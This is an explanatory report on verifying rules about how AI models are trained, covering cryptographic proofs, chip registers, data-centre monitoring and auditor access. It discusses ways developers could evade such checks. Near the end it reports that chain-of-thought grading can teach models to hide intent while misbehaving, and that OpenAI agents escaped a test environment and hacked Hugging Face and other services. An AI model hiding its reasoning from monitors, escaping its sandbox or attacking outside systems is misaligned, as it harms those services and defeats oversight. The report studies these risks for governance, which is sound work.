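A sensible verifier would target some steps rather than choose them all at random. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally come last, so it would recompute the whole final stretch of training. It can also look for stretches where the weights moved unusually far, as Choi and colleagues do. Whatever the method, the developer must not learn which steps the verifier will check until the record is final.

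### Proofs that keep the model secret

Both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data require the developer to show a verifier its weights and data. A company would be reluctant to show them to a regulator, and a government even more reluctant to show them to a rival government. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Cryptography might offer another way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as a way to prove knowledge of a secret without disclosing it. Related techniques let someone prove that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and checking such a proof usually takes far less computation than repeating the calculation.

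In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design for proving how a developer trained a large model (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). They estimate that it would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training. An earlier estimate they cite put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. Most of the saving comes from proving small random samples of the calculation instead of all of it.

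Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to its data, initial weights and a detailed description of one training step. The hash is built in layers so the developer can later prove that one item belongs to the dataset without revealing the others. An auditor then chooses examples at random. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.

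During training, the developer's chips compute hashes of six sets of intermediate values in each layer of the network at every step, and link the hashes into a chain. Separate devices record hashes of the data that passes between machines. Ideally the auditor owns these devices, because a developer that produced all the evidence itself could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened.

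The auditor has committed to a secret random seed and reveals it only once the chain is final. The seed determines which steps to check. For each one, the developer reloads the weights, repeats the calculation and feeds the intermediate numbers into a proof program. The program confirms that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a table's entries is 0.99^4605, or about one in 10²⁰. The auditor sees the proof and the hashes, but not the weights, the data or the description of the model.

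A developer could also use the system to make promises before training, which the auditor would check throughout the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' examples include a limit on computation, the absence of a phase such as reinforcement learning, and a limit on the share of the data that a public classifier flags. The last two closely resemble an imitation-only rule and a restricted-corpus rule. But the researchers warn that such promises need denser sampling and are harder to check than limits on computation, which an oversized run would breach in several conspicuous ways.

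### What the proofs would cost

For a model like Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete training step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. They suggest combining 10 complete proofs with more than 10,000 cheaper ones, each covering a single operation or a few layers, for about $326,000. Five hundred complete proofs would cost $7 million. The 30,000 needed for a 95% chance of catching forbidden steps that make up 0.01% of the run would cost $420 million, over four times the training budget. Many more of the cheaper proofs can be run for the same money, but each one exposes a forbidden step only if it happens to cover something the developer did differently.

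Most of the 2% to 10% overhead comes from making the calculation exactly repeatable, which is normally not worth the trouble for developers. When the team trained a model with seven billion weights on eight chips, repeatability slowed training by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with passages of 8,192, so longer passages might slow it more. The figures for a large model are extrapolations, and common ways of dividing a model among many chips would increase the overhead until someone writes better software.

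Even if training were exactly repeatable, some honest steps would fail a check. Large clusters of chips occasionally make undetected errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of them in a run of this size. If 1,000 of a million steps contained an error, an auditor who fully recomputed 500 steps would have a 39% chance of finding at least one, even in an honest run. The auditor would need a way to tell these errors from cheating, which the team lists as one of 13 open problems.

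Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. This is the most important open problem. The team calls it the riskiest item in its plan and says that a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the system. The team estimates that a working proof of concept will take about 36 months, but that depends on coordinated progress on this and several other problems. Until then, the design is a careful argument that such proofs are feasible, and no regulator could rely on it.

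The current version covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not yet handle the many leading models that activate a small fraction of their weights at a time, and it does not handle reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning would require the developer to commit to the random numbers behind each attempt, so that the proof program could confirm that the model produced that attempt, and then to prove that the reward was calculated as declared.

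Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rewards from fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, because a reward model learned from people's preferences would need a verified training history of its own. This order is awkward for a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning, because the kind of reinforcement learning the ban forbids would become verifiable before the kind it allows.

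### Training outside the declared run

All of these schemes check only a run that the developer has chosen to declare. A proof can show that the sampled steps used the declared data in the declared way, but the developer may have done other training before or after. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design does not yet establish that the initial weights were random, so the declared run might build on a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues close that gap by deriving the initial weights from the data.

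Later training is harder to rule out, because a developer can copy the final weights to other machines and continue there. The network devices in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would reveal extra steps on the machines they monitor, because those steps would create more traffic than the declared ones require, but the devices cannot detect training on other machines.

If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can check them against the hash of the last declared checkpoint, and a mismatch would show that the weights had changed. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, a verifier would need separate proof of which weights produced the model's answers. The company could also keep an altered model for internal use, and outsiders would then have no published weights to check. To show that the training records are complete, a verifier would have to account for every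 computer that could have done undeclared training.

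## Can monitoring data centres show that no forbidden training took place?

Showing that no forbidden training took place requires two checks, because any large enough group of chips can train a model. The verifier has to confirm that the known data centres did only what their owners declared, and that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that could have done the forbidden training. Both checks must be more thorough if breaking the rule takes less computing.

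### How small a violation can be

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a single chip would take over a million days to complete the first stage of training Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning and distillation on smaller models need far less computation.

| Training | Rough number of operations | Days on one chip |
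|---|---|---|
| First stage of Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight model | 10²² | 300 |
| Five passes through 920 of R1's solutions with a model of the same size | 9 × 10¹⁸ | A quarter of a day |

The last two rows assume 512 attempts of 8,000 tokens at each reinforcement learning step and 10,000 tokens per solution for distillation. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but both runs would still be tiny compared with the first. A hundred chips could finish the reinforcement learning in three days, and one server with eight chips could finish the distillation in about an hour.

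Suppose the world has 20 million such chips and a monitoring system covers 99.9% of them. That would be very good coverage for slowing down the largest training runs, because anyone cheating would have at most a thousandth of the world's computing power. But the 20,000 unmonitored chips could still carry out 200 of those reinforcement learning runs at once, every three days. Enforcing a rule on training methods would therefore require a much more complete count of chips than enforcing a rule on training scale.

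### Counting the chips

Most monitoring plans begin with a register of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres (*Summary*, 2026). Many data centres never train AI, and the chip supply chain has a few bottlenecks that governments could watch.

A register shows who holds how many chips, which limits how much training each holder could have done. A company with 1,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁴ operations in a month, a fortieth of what Llama's first stage took. For a small company, the register alone could be almost enough to show whether it broke a limit on very large runs, but not whether it did any reinforcement learning, because 10²⁴ operations is enough for a hundred runs like the one in the table.

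A chip could help inspectors by reporting its location in a message signed with a secret key. MIRI warns that chips would first need better tamper-proofing, because chipmakers did not design current security measures to stop a well-resourced attacker. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the register began.

Even a perfect register does not show what the chips calculate. An inspector standing next to a running computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special equipment, so the verifier also needs tools to check what the registered machines are calculating.

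### Telling training from inference

Most chips that run AI models can also train them. Workload classification means working out whether a machine is running or training a model and, if training, what kind of training it is.

During inference, a model with N weights performs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, and its weights stay the same. Training takes about 6N operations per token, 2N to make the prediction and 4N to calculate how each weight should change. Developers split the training of a large model across many racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, and the racks must exchange results so that they all continue with the same new weights. Racks that only answer prompts mostly exchange text with the outside world.

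A verifier can use this difference by limiting how fast racks can send data to each other. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second per rack. A rack that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, needs only a fiftieth of that. But a rack helping to train a model with a trillion weights might have to send a trillion numbers for each update. At one byte per number, that would take about 28 hours, whereas an ordinary training step usually takes well under a minute.

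A limit like this has the great advantage that nobody has to look at the data. Scher and Thiergart (2025), who give rough feasibility estimates for verification mechanisms in an overview for MIRI, count such limits among the options that deserve more study. The main uncertainty is how far developers could adapt. Researchers already know ways to train with less communication, but there is little public evidence on how well these would work across thousands of racks. Images and video also need much more bandwidth than text, so a limit that works for a chatbot might make a service that watches a screen unusable.

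Wiping the racks' memory at intervals would strengthen the limit on how fast data can leave them. After each wipe, the operator may reload only approved models, so any half-trained model in the rack is lost unless the operator has already sent it elsewhere. At 10 megabytes a second, 36 gigabytes can leave in an hour, which is less than 4% of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that wipes every few minutes would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, even without other measures. Nobody can wipe racks that often yet. In one engineering firm's early test, a wipe that an outsider could verify took about 24 hours for a single rack and apparently missed more than 100 terabytes. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

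The most drastic way to separate training from inference is to change the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train leading models and make inference-only chips instead, for perhaps ten years. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also set the chips to run only approved models. Chips already in data centres could still train models, so the proposal also depends on the register.

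### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Another approach is to check what the machines produced. A device called a network tap records all data entering and leaving a rack, or a hash of that data. The operator declares which program and inputs produced each output. The verifier then chooses some outputs at random, and a separate computer reruns the declared program on the declared inputs to check whether the results match.

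The separate computer can be small because it only has to repeat a sample of the jobs. Suppose an operator disguises 10,000 forbidden jobs as ordinary ones among a billion, and the verifier repeats one job in a thousand, chosen at random. The chance that the verifier misses all 10,000 is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With only 100 forbidden jobs, the verifier would miss them all about 90% of the time, so it also has to limit how much work a single job can contain.

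Recomputation requires training to be exactly repeatable. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because at least two AI companies already use repeatable software for real training runs, and one of them reports a 5% slowdown.

A match shows that the declared program produced the output, but the verifier still has to decide whether that program is allowed. For inference this is fairly easy, because a regulator can approve a short list of programs and models in advance. Without such a list, someone has to read the program and work out whether it trains anything, which is harder because engineers can write the same calculation in many different ways.

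A cruder test does not require reading the program. A fixed model's reply depends only on the model and its prompt, and even a million-token prompt is about two megabytes. To repeat one step of training a trillion-weight model, the separate computer would need the current weights and the running averages that the training program keeps for each one. In a common arrangement, these take up about 14 terabytes, seven million times as much as the prompt. A verifier could therefore require the operator to divide all its traffic into jobs that each have a small input, a small output and a modest amount of computation. These limits would allow ordinary inference but rule out a large training run in its usual form. The test is new, and it is too early to know how well it would work against an operator who designed a training method to fit within the limits.

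### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could eventually provide this assurance while exposing fewer of the operator's secrets. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can then check the proof without seeing the weights.

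The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. An earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae.

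Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Few companies would accept that for every reply, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies after they had been sent. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the chip time, and proving one in ten thousand would add about 0.7%.

FlashProve also covers at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than a normal conversation, and works only for models that activate part of their network for each token. It applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same reply to the same prompt, while most commercial services do neither. Anthropic's engineers do not promise that their paper, formal proofs and running code agree in every detail.

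The more important limit is that the proof covers only the model that answered. It does not show how that model was trained or what the provider's other machines were doing. It could still help to enforce a freeze on training. If a government approved a fixed set of models, a company that secretly trained one of them further and offered it to customers could not produce valid proofs for its replies. The proofs would not detect internal use, so the verifier would also need taps on everything that leaves the data centre.

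### Three rules in order of difficulty

These tools work much better for some rules than for others. The simplest rule to check is a ban on all training, at least in data centres the verifier knows about. Under this ban the weights never change, and the verifier can use every tool above. Limited links, memory wipes and inference-only chips make training slow or impossible, while recomputation and proofs confirm that only approved models are running.

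A limit on the amount of computation is harder to verify because it allows some training, and the verifier has to measure how much. Sometimes this is straightforward. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement between the United States and China in which each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. It points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could oblige their owners to hand over logs of how they used the machines. A verifier who knows how many chips took part and for how long can calculate an upper limit on the run's computation without learning anything about the model. The verifier also has to add runs together, since a developer can train one model in several instalments or at several sites.

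Most draft agreements that set numerical limits cap training computation, which MIRI calls a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The proxy is weakest for reinforcement learning and distillation, which is a good reason for the separate limit on further training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A low enough limit on further training would also catch much reinforcement learning, whatever its method, but it would catch ordinary fine-tuning too.

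Training only by permitted methods is the hardest rule of the three to verify.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | What the developer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The weights never changed | Which models it runs, and samples of its traffic |
| Training below a limit | The total computation in each run and its continuations | How many chips it used, when, and for which run |
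| Training by permitted methods only | Where every example and every score came from | Its data, its training programs and how it calculates rewards |

The best verification tools work by obstructing all training, so they cannot be used for the third rule, which allows only imitation training. If racks can exchange updates for a permitted text-prediction run, they can also exchange them for a forbidden reinforcement learning run. Inference-only chips would be useful for a freeze, but developers could not use them for the permitted imitation training.

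### Why the method is hard to see

Much of reinforcement learning is inference. The model first has to write its attempts, at 2N operations per token, and the training program then updates the weights at 6N per token. Suppose a developer has the model make 16 attempts at each problem and trains it on only one of them. If all the attempts are the same length, the cost for each token of training text is

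16 × 2N + 6N = 38N

Ordinary inference accounts for 32N of this, or about 84%. In general, if the developer keeps one attempt in k, inference's share is 2k ÷ (2k + 6), or k ÷ (k + 3).

| Attempts for each one used in training | Share of the arithmetic that is inference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 16 | 84% |
| 64 | 96% |

GRPO normally trains on every attempt, so it belongs in the first row, while expert iteration on hard problems belongs in a lower row. The inference share is even higher when measured by time, because chips are less efficient when generating text one token at a time than when processing a whole passage at once.

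A machine that generates attempts does the same calculation as one that serves customers. The weights do not change while it runs, and a proof of inference would be valid for each attempt. Inference-only chips could also generate the attempts. Developers often use separate machines for attempts and for updates, so a monitor that watches only the machines generating attempts would detect no training.

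The answer checker is also hard for monitors to detect. Running a test suite takes an ordinary processor a few seconds, and customers do it constantly. When a company's coding assistant writes a program for a customer and runs the tests, the company has the model's attempt and the test results, and it may keep both for good commercial reasons. If it later decides to use them as training data, that decision leaves no trace on the machines where the customer's work took place.

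The remaining option is to check the update itself, which a verifier with full records of a declared update can do by repeating it. Proofs about a declared run may one day allow this without exposing the weights. But the program that updates the weights receives only texts and numbers. A score of 1 could come from a person's preference or from a test suite, and in expert iteration the program receives no score. The verifier would have to trace each text and score back to its origin, through machines that did no training.

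In principle, the tools for monitoring inference could help with this. If taps recorded a hash of everything that every model wrote, a verifier could check whether a training file contained any of it. The record would have to cover every data centre that could have produced the text, including those in other countries, and exact hashes would miss any text that someone had reworded. Enforcing a rule about how one model is trained would therefore require a record of nearly all inference, even though the rule's appeal was that it required inspecting only the training.

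### What existing proposals do about methods

Work on verifying AI agreements tends to treat the choice of rule as a separate question. Under any rule, the verifier has to identify which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run the test the rule requires. Governments can therefore pay for the verification equipment before they settle on a rule. However, the tests require very different amounts of information. A verifier can count operations using a few numbers from each run, but may need all of the training data to establish where it came from.

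Scher and Thiergart single out several options as promising or neglected, including limits on links, specifications of how a model should behave, and using AI to help with verification. Limits on links address whether large-scale training happens, and behaviour specifications address the finished model. If both sides trusted the AI, it could perhaps help to read training programs and data, which is the part of checking the third rule that takes the most labour.

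*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closest to a rule on methods. It would allow medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would confirm that developers used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. A whitelist makes inspection easier because anything unfamiliar counts as a violation, so inspectors don't have to understand a new algorithm well enough to classify it. However, the check has a different purpose from a training-method rule, because the agreement relies on limits on computation to hold capability down. The check supplements those limits by helping inspectors detect forbidden research, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had carried it out.

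To monitor research itself, the agreement relies mainly on tracking the people who could do it. Only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute, and governments would learn what they were doing through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

### AI 2040 and the case for starting with inference

The most detailed recent plan to use these tools is *Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published in July in *AI 2040*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and in their scenario the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

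Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the plan's rules for chips. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government halt their work. Any data centre that trains AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its runs, and be able to prove it is running the code it claims to run.

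The plan's technical checks focus first on showing that a cluster produces nothing except verified inference. They include removing the fast network between racks, limiting the slower one, tapping and recomputing traffic, and wiping memory. Starting with inference makes sense because it has a short list of permitted programs, its weights are fixed, and the checks need to expose relatively little. A government that wanted a halt within a year or two also could not wait for proofs of training, which are further from working.

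But checking that data centres run only inference suits a halt in training, and the plan is not a permanent halt. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause in development of a couple of years, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes dozens of companies catching up with the leaders, which they could hardly do without training. Once training resumes, a tool that only detects training is little help in deciding whether that training is acceptable. Work on verifying training therefore has to start well before anyone needs it, even if verifying inference comes first. The work also has to start early for a rule on training methods, because such a rule permits training from the first day.

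Opinions differ on how ready even the first stage is. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is fairly optimistic. It supposes that the measures would take about a year to put in place and guesses that developers would need at least another year to find algorithms that get around them, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also considers verification possible, and gives "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that operators could prove. The company develops verification tools, so it has an interest in the answer. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira that the United States lacks the technology to establish with confidence that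 China has stopped.

The state of the field seems closer to Harris's view for now. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs, sensors and secure hardware, and kept returning to how to make them work under real conditions. They are building and testing components, but a network of taps and recomputing servers across two countries' data centres is still a design.

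The plan's optimistic estimate is that about 0.1% of computing would stay outside the system, the same share as in the example of 20 million chips. That may be good enough for a plan meant to delay superintelligence, but it is far too much for a ban on a method that a hundred chips can carry out in three days.

Semafor's reporter compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside self-interest. Other critics objected to surveillance. Astral Codex Ten replied that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies, and that the rules would probably raise chip prices by a few percent. This is a reasonable answer for a register of chips. It is less convincing for a rule on training methods, because inspectors would have to examine what the chips are computing, which is more intrusive than counting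 pills in a pharmacy.

### Assurance and secrets

Nuclear arms inspectors also had to distinguish between similar permitted and forbidden items. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A permitted and a forbidden training run may also start from the same base model, but no instrument outside the building can detect whether a run uses preferences or test results, so the verifier has to look at the run's contents.

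Governments resist inspection of the contents most. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections could settle the matter, but they were also opportunities to spy. War on the Rocks recounts that the two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The article argues that with AI, each gain in assurance may expose something valuable, and each attempt to protect secrets leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement can then use to demand more intrusive checks.

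A verifier can recompute a model's work and still protect its weights fairly well, because the weights are so large. If the recomputing server can leak no more than 1,000 bits a second, leaking a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would take about 250 years. But leaking a ten-page description of how to train it, at 30,000 characters, would take four minutes. The training method is often what a company or government most wants to keep from its rivals, and the third rule requires the verifier to examine it.

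RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses a game-theoretic model of two rival states, recommends investing in hardware and computing methods that demonstrate compliance without exposing sensitive information. Some recent Nvidia chips can already do this on a limited scale for data that is not very sensitive. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise argues that investing in verification now affects which agreements will be politically possible later. *AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public. If rivals already knew each other's methods, inspections would reveal little new, although the training data might still contain private or commercial material.

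RAND's model also suggests that detection deters less as rivals come to believe that artificial general intelligence is near, because little time remains to punish whoever is caught. RAND advises governments to build domestic registers, licensing and audits first, because a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove anything about it to others.

A national regulator has an easier task than a rival state. It can order a company to open its records and can prosecute an official who leaks them, so it might be able to enforce a rule on training methods that could not be verified under a treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that even rival states could enforce fine-grained limits if they placed human auditors throughout each other's laboratories, where people discuss what the computers are for.

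## What can documents, auditors and insiders establish?

The engineers who set up a training run know where its examples came from, and whether a score of 1 meant that someone liked an answer or that the answer passed a test. Monitoring equipment in a data centre can reveal almost none of this. A regulator can ask for a written account, send auditors, or hope that an employee comes forward.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

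The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation of the training process. It must describe the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise and how much computation the training took. It must also say where the data came from and how the company selected and filtered it. An honest description would probably reveal whether a developer had used outcome-based reinforcement learning.

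The company gives this technical file to the EU's AI Office or a national authority only on request. Businesses that build on the model get a shorter set of documents, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and web domains, and whether the company trained on AI-generated data, including through distillation. Companies that release free open-source models must also publish the summary, but they need the technical file only if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

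The Act does not require anyone to compare the file with the training run. The Commission can demand more information and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading answers. But according to the Act's preamble, the AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, and enforcing an imitation-only rule would need something close to that kind of check. Companies also have little reason to lie about their training methods now, because the Act does not forbid any of the methods they must report, but a ban would give them a reason to lie.

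### A training rule that developers broke by accident

Even an honest developer can be wrong about its own training. Leading models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may reveal things that training has discouraged in the final answer, such as an intent to misbehave. If an automated grader, often another language model, penalizes such remarks during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. Laboratories that want to monitor the reasoning therefore try to hide it from graders. This is a small rule about training methods, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken it.

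In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes two other cases. One was a separate error affecting fewer than one sample in 10,000, which Anthropic had already disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card, the report published with the model. The other involved the older Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid exposing the model's reasoning to the reward calculation at all.

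OpenAI found its own violation by building a program to detect this kind of training and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of the grader's exact input would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of the examples contain reasoning, the chance of seeing none in 100 is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If only one example in 10,000 contained reasoning, the same inspection would miss the error 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the score changes.

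An auditor could adapt that test to a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning by changing a correct final answer to a wrong one. If the score falls, the grader may be a mislabelled answer checker. But a reward model that had learned that people prefer correct answers would also give a lower score, so the auditor would still have to find out how the developer made the grader.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings, and the reviewer mostly agreed that the accident had probably done little harm. OpenAI also added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but it did not reveal how much reinforcement learning it does, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers this the most important missing fact. The reviewer suggests that the whole run might have come to ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5% would be 150 billion, which is a lot of training. The reviewer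 also says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to look good. Someone enforcing a law against a reluctant company has to assume roughly that.

### What auditors on site could confirm

An auditor with the code, the logs and permission to question staff could check a declared run quite thoroughly. They could read the code to see whether the program computes only the prediction loss. They could also sample the fine-tuning examples and ask the developer to document where each came from, treating any undocumented example as a violation. This requirement would be reasonable for a fine-tuning set of 800,000 examples but unworkable for trillions of tokens of web text, since nobody can document who wrote most of it. The auditor could question engineers separately and check whether their accounts of how they produced the data match. To look for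 undeclared runs, the auditor could compare the declared runs with the records of every job on the company's machines.

Companies have started to give outsiders access, though not to check compliance with rules on how AI is trained. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By late November, they had agreed to the following assessments, among others.

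| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records |
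| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the access had begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Excluding customer data could leave a serious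 gap in checking compliance with a training-method rule, because a company can train on customers' saved coding sessions.

OpenAI announced its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can get source code, training data and checkpoints if their work requires them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will also receive results from reinforcement learning runs, along with the available reasoning and rewards. This is most of what an auditor would need to check whether those runs followed a rule on training methods. Apollo's questions already include whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls.

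The main weakness is limited scope. OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance which claims, models and periods to examine, and METR's first assessment covers a single run, so neither arrangement can show that no other training took place. A forbidden run could be far smaller than the one METR is studying, and a developer would be very unlikely to propose it for assessment.

Access to staff is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved, and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Under the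 terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised.

### OpenAI's pauses of reinforcement learning

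OpenAI restricted its own training several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how outsiders would monitor a rule on training methods. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first halted work in its research clusters that let leading models run code or reach the internet, then restored it piece by piece. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

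OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

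These were real restrictions on a training method, and OpenAI says they caused great cost and delay. But they applied to particular runs and were meant to allow time for better security, not to limit capability. The two-week pause also depended on whether OpenAI intended to deploy a model, which is hard for an outsider to establish.

The public evidence that OpenAI stopped anything is almost entirely its own account. In August, it said only that it intended to involve external organisations. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the model Astra, but the official's confirmation concerned only the release. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites.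 It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

Business Day reports that Transluce found agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had tried to hack an education department website. The agents left traces on other people's computers, but stopping a training run leaves none, so outsiders knew less about OpenAI's pause in training than about the agents. There is no sign that OpenAI secretly kept training, but its public announcements would have been the same if it had.

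An auditor could now check such a pause more easily. OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning with tools for its more capable models, and uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If OpenAI keeps records from that system, they would show whether reinforcement learning continued after the announced date. The older system did not cover every training run that used tools, so OpenAI might not have a complete record for earlier periods.

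### Employees who report violations

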